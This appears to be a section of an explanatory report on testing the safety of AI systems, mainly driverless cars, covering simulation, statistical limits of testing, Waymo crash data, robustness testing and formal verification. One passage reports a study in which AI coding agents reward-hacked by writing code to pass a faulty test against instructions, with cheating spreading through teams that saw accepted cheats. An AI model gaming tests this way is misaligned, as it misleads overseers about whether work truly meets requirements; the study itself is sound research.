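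### Simulating interactions

Hazard analysis identifies interactions but does not show how they develop over months of driving. Holmes and Kannan suggest using agent-based simulation to study this. At each time step, every simulated car or pedestrian responds to its surroundings according to its own simple rules, and the modeller records what happens to the traffic as a whole.

Suppose each simulated pedestrian has a small chance of stepping out in front of a driverless car, and this chance rises by a tenth every time a car stops for them. After about 24 stops, the pedestrian is ten times as likely to step out. If every pedestrian learns this way, a car that used to face one demand every ten hours will face one every hour. Its detector must then meet a target ten times stricter, just as it would if the car moved to a busy shopping district. Every car has worked as intended, but their dependable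 braking has made people more likely to step out.

One simulation run is not enough, because the result depends on chance and on the modeller's assumptions. Modellers repeat each run with different random numbers and then vary settings such as traffic density, speed and how fast pedestrians learn. Ten settings with five values each give almost 9.8 million combinations, which would take 113 days at one run per second.

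A guided search is quicker. The modellers score each run by how close it comes to a hazard, for instance by the shortest distance between a person and a moving car. They make small changes to the worst runs, simulate them again and repeat the process. People must then check whether a dangerous run could happen on a real street or is caused by a quirk of the simulator.

A simulation can show only the interactions that its model allows. If the simulated pedestrians have no memory, they will never learn to step out more often, however many times the simulation is run. Omitting details of the machine itself can matter just as much. Hugues and Cancila describe a delivery robot whose navigation software might use so much power that the battery runs out, or so much processor time that other functions run late. A simulation that assumes computing takes no time or power would show neither problem.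 They also warn that a safety mechanism can create new problems. For example, a robot with an oversensitive attack detector may react to attacks that aren't happening.

The control structure from STPA gives modellers a starting list of interactions to include. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *AIC-Based Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios (Black Swan Events) Discovery Method*, suggest a way to extend this list. Designers take a known interaction and change its strength, direction or whether it helps or hinders. For example, an aircraft's collision-avoidance system normally advises the pilot. If designers imagine it controlling the pilot instead, they may think of a stressed pilot who follows every recommendation without question. Al-Shareefy and colleagues illustrate the method with such examples but do not test whether designers who use it find more real hazards.

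### Testing people and AI systems together

The rules for simulated pedestrians are guesses about how real pedestrians behave. A more direct approach is to test the AI together with the people and other AI systems it will work with. The 2016 Tesla crash shows why, since no test of the car alone could show a driver paying too little attention to the road. Tests with people are slow, and dangerous ones are unethical. Tests with several AI agents, meaning AI models that use tools and carry out tasks with little human direction, are much easier to repeat.

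The largest study of this kind, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), examined cheating on programming tasks. It comprised 17 experiments with six commercial models, and the design and analysis of each were fixed in advance. Each agent had to write a program and check it with a set of tests, including a faulty one that required a wrong answer. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report it, while an agent that wrote code to produce the wrong answer was cheating.

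In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code. The record usually labelled programs "accepted" if they had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if they had not. The table gives results from several of the experiments, all with the same model.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7 per cent |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4 per cent |
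| A teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" | 94 per cent |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68 per cent |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34 per cent |

A test of this model on its own would have suggested that cheating was uncommon. Some of the cheating in teams did not come from copying, since 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round of one experiment, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling the agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams after Vaid removed it from the team instructions. In STPA terms, the automatic checker gave an unsafe command by accepting code that broke the rules, and the agents' instructions said that it would accept such code.

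Vaid also tested how far cheating spread in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Where planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share at that point was 12 per cent. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

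The timing of warnings mattered in smaller teams. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did if it was already labelled "accepted" in the record. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

The experiments give good evidence that exposure caused cheating, because Vaid changed what agents saw while keeping the task the same. It is less clear how far the result extends to other models and jobs. One OpenAI model supplied 16,129 of the 20,111 agents, a total that counts an agent once for each round it took part in. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat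 in most of the experiments. The results are therefore better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start in ordinary use.

Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes unwanted behaviour that seems to have spread among a swarm of agents through a message board. The foundation considers it unclear how strongly the behaviour spread, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing which agents would see a cheat.

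Wider testing soon involves too many combinations to run them all. Ten models can form 715 different teams of four if a model may appear more than once, and testers may also need to vary the task, the instructions and the people involved. Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations to test. A control structure can help by showing which agents will read one another's work and who decides whether to accept it.

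## How much safety can testing demonstrate?

Hazard analysis helps engineers decide what to test, but they also need to know how much testing is enough. Suppose the driverless car's pedestrian detector is allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Engineers test it on 10,000 demands, and it detects everyone in time. This result isn't conclusive, because a detector with exactly a one in 10,000 chance of failing on each demand would have a 37 per cent chance of passing all 10,000.

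### The limit after a test without failures

Let *p* be the probability that the detector fails on a demand. It passes a single demand with probability 1 − *p* and, if the demands are independent, it passes *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The engineers look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so

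*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This value is the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure probability. Engineers can also rearrange the formula to find how much failure-free testing they need to meet a target. The table is again based on an assumed rate of one demand on the car every ten hours.

| Target | Failure-free testing | Time for 100 vehicles running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per demand (the detector) | 30,000 demands | 4 months |
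| 10⁻⁶ per demand (braking as a whole) | 3 million demands | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour (a critical aircraft system) | 3 billion hours | 3,400 years |

A car maker could afford the detector's test. The braking test would need thousands of cars, and nobody could carry out the aircraft test.

The 95 per cent is the minimum chance that a detector worse than the limit would fail at least once during the test. A detector that passes without a failure does not necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit, because that also depends on how likely it was to meet the limit before the test.

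A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the engineers would need 47,000 demands to support the same target. Even a detector ten times better than its target has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 demands.

### What the limit assumes

The calculation treats the demands as independent. Suppose the car meets the same 3,000 people ten times each, and the detector always responds to a given person in the same way. The 30,000 demands then provide only as much evidence as 3,000, and the limit is one in 1,000. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider independence an approximation at best for a car's safety monitor, because its successive decisions are linked. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for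 such links by adding a second unknown, the probability that the software fails again immediately after a failure.

The test demands must also occur in the same proportions as real ones. If only 300 of the 30,000 come at dusk, passing all 300 shows only that the failure probability at dusk is no more than one in 100. In a city where a fifth of demands come at dusk, missing one person in 500, or 20 times the target, would still be consistent with the test results. The engineers would have to collect more demands at dusk, because more daylight testing would not help.

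Another assumption is that neither the system nor its surroundings change. An update violates this assumption, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that software can also change while running, for instance as data build up in its memory. A thousand one-hour tests might never reveal a fault that appears only after a week of continuous use.

Finally, testers have to recognise every failure. If they overlook half of them, a clean record supports a limit of only 6/*n*. Failures can be hard to recognise. When a safety monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the outcome does not show whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that engineers must work out what would have happened without braking, which depends on a model of how everyone would have moved. They also found that records that count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic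 claims, even when assessors try to interpret them cautiously.

### Why very high reliability is out of reach

Two 1993 papers made the classic case that testing alone cannot demonstrate very high reliability. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to observe one failure.

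Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer knows only that a system has run for *t₀* hours without failure, the probability that it will survive another *t* hours is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

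Developers fix faults as they find them, so reliability should improve during a test, and researchers have built statistical models to predict this improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted one to an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extrapolating the trend, they estimated that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the flight target. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

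Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that often cause failures appear early, leaving those that rarely do. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input and that engineers can test much faster than real time. Whether the car's braking function qualifies depends on the simulator. At ten seconds per simulated demand, 100 computers could run three million demands in under four days, but the result would apply to real streets only if the simulator reproduced the circumstances behind one-in-a-million failures. Checking that would require a great many real demands.

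Neither paper concerns machine learning, but the arithmetic is the same for any system that engineers treat as a black box. Testing can still demonstrate a target of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, so the argument matters most for whole systems whose failures can kill people.

### What prior evidence can add

Aircraft makers examine a design as well as testing the aircraft, so they have some confidence before the first test flight. Bayesian inference can combine the two kinds of evidence. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior they choose.

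Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less of them. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure probability is no higher than some engineering goal. They then search all the priors that fit this belief for the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. If *θ* is the prior confidence, *ε* the engineering goal and *p* the looser limit that the assessor wants to claim, the confidence after *n* demands without failure is at least

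*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

In the worst case, a good system only just meets the goal, and a bad one only just exceeds the claimed limit, which makes it the hardest kind of bad system to detect by testing.

Suppose the car's engineers aimed for 10⁻⁶ during development and want to be 95 per cent confident that the detector meets its target of 10⁻⁴. If they are 90 per cent confident before testing that they reached 10⁻⁶, they need about 7,500 failure-free demands instead of 30,000. If they are 50 per cent confident, they need about 30,000, so their prior confidence doesn't reduce the testing needed. If they are 10 per cent confident, they need about 52,000.

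The method also cannot support a claim stronger than the engineering goal, however long the test runs, because the assessor has expressed no belief about anything better. An assessor who starts with 95 per cent confidence in the goal needs no test at all. Littlewood and Strigini had already noticed that, to have even odds of a million hours without failure after only 1,000 hours of testing, an observer essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

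Any saving in testing therefore depends on where the prior confidence comes from. For conventional software, it can come from design reviews, proofs and the record of similar products. Engineers have much less evidence for a large neural network, whose logic they cannot inspect. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting the confidence from simpler safety subsystems that can stop the car without machine learning, so the saving would come mainly from the car's architecture.

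Bloomfield and Rushby combine conservative inference with staged deployment, which they call bootstrapping. They calculate that if an assessor is 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. A small fleet that will run for 100,000 hours in its first year would then need only 10,000 hours of failure-free testing. A first year without failure would supply evidence for a larger fleet in the second.

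They also discuss an objection from Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, that this practice exposes the earliest users to more risk. They accept the point but consider the practice ethical if the risk is tolerable from the first day. Koopman rejects bootstrapping that starts from tests alone, so this defence also depends on the prior.

### What driverless cars have demonstrated

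In 2016 Kalra and Paddock's RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. At the time, according to GlobalSpec, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

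Using conservative inference, Zhao and colleagues reduce the required test distance to 69 million miles if there is 90 per cent prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, but raise it to 476 million miles if that confidence is 10 per cent.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. They had been in about 180 crashes with a reported injury, 82 per cent fewer than the roughly 1,020 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

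Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that US regulators require. Its benchmark for human drivers comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, and covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the benchmark to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

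The second adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The cars are also sometimes empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Neither issue affects the comparison of crashes in which an airbag deployed, which also shows a reduction of 82 per cent.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, separately analysed about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 81 per cent for injury crashes and 68 per cent for all police-reportable crashes. The analysis is not wholly independent, because the mileage came from Waymo and the crash reports from the companies. But different researchers, using their own method to clean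 the data, found nearly the same reduction in injuries.

The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's cars have been in fewer injury crashes than average drivers in these places. It does not show that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver, because the benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers. Waymo also had no data on traffic by time of day, so it could not adjust for night driving.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would give an upper limit of 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate of 1.09. Waymo considers the mileage too small to draw a conclusion about deaths and does not report them separately.

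Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, about three instead of 58. This is encouraging, but a machine might avoid most everyday crashes and still have a rare fault that kills several people. According to Zhao and colleagues, the RAND method requires about five billion miles of driving to demonstrate a death rate 20 per cent below that of human drivers, roughly 18 times Waymo's total.

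The results also differ from city to city. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles, largely because the benchmark crash rate for human drivers is much higher in San Francisco. In Atlanta, its cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, but average human drivers would have had only about two, with a 15 per cent chance of none. None of the cities has much snow. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. A maker that enters a snowy city or an unfamiliar kind of road therefore starts with little direct evidence of its cars' safety there.

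The 271.3 million miles also span many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo justifies combining the versions by noting that smaller groups of miles would weaken the statistics and that most of the miles are recent. The combined average could still hide a release that was worse than the ones before it.

A fleet this large can at least detect a big increase in injuries quickly. If Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, they would have about three injury crashes in that time, while human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. A software release that drove as badly as the average human would therefore stand out within weeks. For deaths, the fleet would need to drive 275 million miles, which would take 16 months without a software change.

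Waymo evaluates each new release against its own acceptance criteria and safety case before deploying it, and does not use the crash comparison to approve releases. This practice seems common, since the companies interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) combined test results with engineering judgement and had no universal threshold for release.

### Reusing evidence after an update

A retrained detector may miss people the old one detected, so an update weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, because a repair for a rare failure can introduce a frequent one. They thought the only way to become confident in a fix was to run the new software for a long time without a failure.

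Makers can recover some of the lost evidence by repeating tests. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) recommends analysing what the update could affect, retesting the system in simulated scenarios and revising the requirements and the safety argument. Engineers could also replay the sensor recordings from 30,000 old demands through a new pedestrian detector. This would be a fresh test of the 3/*n* kind only if the developers had kept those recordings out of the training data. Replay is less informative about the whole car, because a version that drives differently would have approached each person differently.

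Zhao and colleagues calculated how much an old version's mileage can count as evidence of a new version's safety. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The assessor then states how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
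|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 0 |
| 99 per cent | 19 million |
| 80 per cent | 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles of testing. At 80 per cent confidence, the new version needs far more testing than the old one did. This seemingly absurd result arises because the assessor had 90 per cent prior confidence that the old version met its safety goal, but states no such belief about the new version, only a comparison between the two.

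A longer clean record for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. An enormous number of clean miles suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, which gives more weight to the possibility that the new version is worse and misses the target.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) adds an assessor's direct belief about the new situation. In its example, a car's software stays the same while the season changes from winter to summer. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult scenarios make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. The example uses a modest target of at most one failure in 1,000 scenarios.

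In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. After 200 summer scenarios, the winter evidence raises the assessor's confidence from 84 to 90 per cent. More winter driving adds less and less confidence, because the assessor is still unsure whether summer is worse.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, and updates may be harder to handle than a change of season. An assessor can compare two seasons using weather and traffic records, without any test driving. No equivalent records exist for a retrained network, so much of the confidence that it is no worse than the old one would have to come from testing it, which reusing old evidence was supposed to avoid.

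## How can robustness to unfamiliar conditions be tested?

A record of failure-free miles supports claims only about conditions like those the cars drove in. A manufacturer also needs to know how its cars will behave in conditions that are rare in or missing from that record. In November 2026, Waymo lost permission to carry passengers on California's freeways without a driver, largely because its cars kept entering lanes closed for road works.

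### The freeway closures

The problem had started months earlier. The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 times that Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones that spring. Near Phoenix, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane. Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 cars. The recall notice, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), gives 16 June as the start of the software update. Freeway rides later resumed.

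On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the driverless service from freeways, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five metropolitan areas that had them, but continued on city streets. The company said the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries.

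Road works are common, but every closure has its own arrangement of cones, signs and vehicles, and some arrangements will be new to the software. The November entries show that the June update was not enough, though it may have made such mistakes rarer. Before the DMV lifts the restriction, it wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

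### Altered and adversarial inputs

In the simplest robustness test, engineers take an image whose correct answer they know and alter it in a way that should not change that answer, such as blurring it or adding artificial fog. They then check whether the network still gets it right. The altered images need no new labels, so 1,000 pictures of lane closures, each with ten kinds of alteration at five strengths, provide 50,000 tests. If the network misses cones that a person can still see, engineers have found a definite weakness. A pass covers only that one altered image, and artificial fog may lack whatever makes real fog difficult.

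An adversarial test looks for the most damaging small change. During training, an algorithm calculates how each parameter affects the loss. Testers can use the same calculus to find how each pixel affects it, and then move every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the loss worse:

x ← x + η · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the image, L is the loss, η is the step size, and ∇ₓL lists how the loss changes with each pixel. If a pixel moves further than a limit ε from its original value, the testers pull it back to the limit. They repeat these steps many times from several random starting points, a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). Pixel brightness usually has 256 levels, from 0 to 255, so a limit of 1/255 lets each pixel change by one level, which nobody would notice.

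PGD can be very effective, but its failure to find a bad input is weak evidence that none exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches with PGD. On 1,080 sentence-classification tasks, SuperSimple found a counterexample (an allowed input that breaks the requirement) in all 662 cases that had one. The developers of the winning tool proposed a separate set of 60 artificial tasks, some with counterexamples designed to escape this kind of search. SuperSimple found no counterexamples in that set, while the winning tool found 45 and the runner-up, from a different team, found 39.

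Changing pixels independently also imitates weather poorly. The National Academies point out that simple image changes often cannot describe the shifts that matter in most applications, and suggest training a generative model to produce realistic variations and checking the network against them.

### Covering combinations of conditions

A car might handle cones in daylight and open lanes at night but fail when it meets cones at night. Combinatorial testing looks for failures like this without trying every combination. If engineers list four conditions with three possibilities each, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but nine tests can cover every pair of possibilities from different conditions.

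| Test | Light | Weather | Lane or ramp | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Open | Light |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Lane closed by cones | Heavy |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Ramp closed by signs | Slowed by police |
| 4 | Dusk | Dry | Lane closed by cones | Slowed by police |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Ramp closed by signs | Light |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | Open | Heavy |
| 7 | Night | Dry | Ramp closed by signs | Heavy |
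| 8 | Night | Rain | Open | Slowed by police |
| 9 | Night | Fog | Lane closed by cones | Light |

If any one possibility or pair always makes the car fail, at least one of these tests will reveal it. But the tests include only 36 of the 108 possible sets of three. For example, none has cones on a rainy night. Covering every set of three would take 27 tests. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Twenty conditions with three possibilities each have about 3.5 billion combinations, but a few dozen tests can cover all the pairs.

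The guarantee covers only failures that always occur under the tested conditions. A car that enters one coned-off lane in 100 would have a 97 per cent chance of passing all three tests with cones. Engineers also cannot use the 3/*n* formula to calculate a failure probability from these results, because the tests don't reflect how often each condition occurs on the road.

A more serious limitation is that the list of conditions may be incomplete. If nobody has thought of police slowing the traffic, no test will combine it with rain. The National Academies recommend analysing the operational domain for possible sources of variation and examining collected data for the ways in which real scenes differ, though neither method can guarantee a complete list.

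### Searching a simulator for failures

Falsification uses the guided search described earlier for simulated traffic to test one precise requirement, such as staying out of a closed lane. Let θ be the conditions engineers can vary in the simulator, and let ρ(θ) be the safety margin, which is negative when the car breaks the requirement. An optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest value of a quantity, looks for a θ that makes ρ(θ) negative.

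Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour, and detects the cones from 100 metres away. It takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 15 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, so it stops with 10 metres to spare. The optimiser then tests a wetter road, where braking drops to 5.5 metres per second squared and the margin falls to about 3 metres. Because the margin shrank, the optimiser tests an even wetter road. At 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 105 metres to stop and ends up 5 metres inside the closure.

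The margin makes the search efficient. A tester who recorded only "pass" for the first two runs would not know that the second came closer to failure. But this works less well with a learned component, because a tiny change in an image can switch the network's output from "cones" to "open road". The margin may then drop suddenly, without a gradual decline to guide the optimiser towards the failure.

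Each failure that the search finds is a repeatable example, but finding none doesn't guarantee that the car is safe. The tool SobolBox, which tests networks instead of using a driving simulator, has the same limitation. It samples inputs, refines the worst ones and may conclude that a requirement holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these conclusions as "high-confidence but unsound", and Ladner and colleagues penalised it for two wrong answers on a set of 21 tasks.

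### Proving that a network cannot fail

Formal verification can cover every input in a stated set, including those that nobody tests. The usual requirement is local robustness. Let x₀ be an image, c its correct label and f_j(x) the network's score for label j. The network is robust around x₀ if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, f_c(x) > f_j(x) for all j ≠ c.

The symbol ‖x − x₀‖∞ means the largest change to any single pixel. In words, if no pixel changes by more than ε, the correct label still gets the highest score.

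A tiny network shows how a proof works. Its only input, x, is a change in brightness between −1 and 1. Two units compute h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). The output is m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂, the score for "cones" minus the score for "open road", so the network is right whenever m is positive.

In bound propagation, a verifier passes the whole range of x through the network. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so m is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct but useless because it is negative. The calculation allowed both units to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

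A better calculation tracks how each unit depends on x. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is never above the line (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1, so m is at least 0.5. The network is therefore right for every value in the range.

Splitting the range of x at zero also works. If x is zero or more, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so m is at least 0.5. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so m is again at least 0.5. Leading tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. Each split doubles the number of cases, so splitting 50 units in a network could produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

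At the 2026 competition, the organisers ran 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track, each with a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94 per cent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It gave one wrong answer. The table shows its results on some of the networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Tasks | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
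| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classification | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classification | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

In 2025 the National Academies, drawing on the 2023 contest, described small networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as difficult and VGG16 as a problem for computer memory. By 2026 the winning tool could solve most of the tasks for these networks. The percentages of tasks solved don't measure progress exactly, partly because the people who propose tasks often remove the easy ones. Difficulty also depends on more than network size, since some VGG16 tasks change only one pixel.

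These networks are still far smaller than the largest ones in use. VGG16 dates from 2014. In 2023, Google researchers described a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, about 160 times as many as VGG16 and 290,000 times as many as the larger of the two small vision transformers in the table. Meta's Llama 3.1 language model, released in 2024, has up to 405 billion parameters.

Even a successful proof may not show how a network will behave on the street. The winner proved robustness in 93 of 100 cases in one set of tasks, but the camera in those tasks moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and a camera on a moving car shakes far more. A proof that covers small changes to one image also doesn't cover the next image. Nor does robustness guarantee accuracy, since a network that answered "cones" to everything would be perfectly robust around every picture of cones and wrong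 about pictures of anything else.

Training a network to be easier to verify can make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 to small colour photographs. It classified 57 per cent of the unaltered test images correctly, and the verifier could certify only 35 per cent as correct and robust. With a limit of 2/255, a network of the same design classified 84 per cent correctly, and 66 per cent could be certified.

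Verification is most informative when a network has few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers describing two aircraft, so a proof can cover a range of encounters. Researchers can give an image network some of this advantage by attaching a generator, as the National Academies suggest. In one set of tasks, a generator turns five numbers into a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates that distance. The winner proved that the estimate stays within its limits in eight of 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. These proofs cover only the pictures the generator can produce, so engineers would still have to show that those pictures resemble real scenes.

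Whether a proof can be trusted also depends on the program that produces it. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. This may be a real advance, but the contest results cannot confirm it. The organisers treat a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the people who proposed these tasks had removed the images for which a strong PGD search found a counterexample. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tasks.

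### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee but works with a classifier of any size. Engineers keep n labelled images out of the training data. For each one, they calculate a score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, so a high score indicates a bad answer. They choose an error rate α, sort the scores in ascending order, and use the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a threshold q. For a new image, they calculate 1 − p for every possible label and include in the prediction set each label that scores at most q.

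With 999 images and an error rate of 1 per cent, q is the 990th score. If q is 0.93, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.07. If the network then gives a blurred shape probabilities of 0.60 for "cone", 0.30 for "person", 0.08 for "post" and 0.02 for "bin", the set is cone, person and post, so a car programmed to be cautious would allow for a person.

The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99 per cent chance of being among the lowest 990. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, but a bad network's sets will usually be larger and less useful.

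The 99 per cent is an average over all conditions. If 1 per cent of images show road works at night, the sets could omit the correct label in all of them and still meet the guarantee. Stricter error rates also need more data. For an error rate of 10⁻⁴, engineers need at least 9,999 images, because with fewer the method has to include every label in every set. Even then, the rate applies to single images, not to demands, each of which involves a run of similar images.

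Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because a new score is no longer equally likely to take every place in the ranking. Suppose the 999 images come from clear weather, and in fog the correct label's score exceeds 0.93 in 15 per cent of images. The sets then contain the correct label only 85 per cent of the time, and the calculation doesn't reveal the change. If the probability of every event differs by at most δ between the old and new conditions, coverage falls by at most δ. But engineers need data from the new conditions to estimate δ, and they have none when fog first arrives.

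A prediction set also cannot include a label that the network lacks. For example, if the network has no label for any kind of road closure, the set cannot include one at any threshold.

### Detecting inputs outside the operational design domain

A car can detect some departures from its operational design domain with conventional equipment, for example by comparing its position with a map or measuring the outside temperature. Unfamiliar objects and layouts are harder to detect. A common approach uses features, the numbers that a network calculates from an image before it assigns a label. A novelty detector measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images and raises an alarm if the distance is above a threshold.

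Engineers can set the detector's threshold with the same ranking method as in conformal prediction, so that about 1 per cent of familiar images cause false alarms. They cannot similarly guarantee how many unfamiliar images the detector will catch, because nobody has a representative sample of such images.

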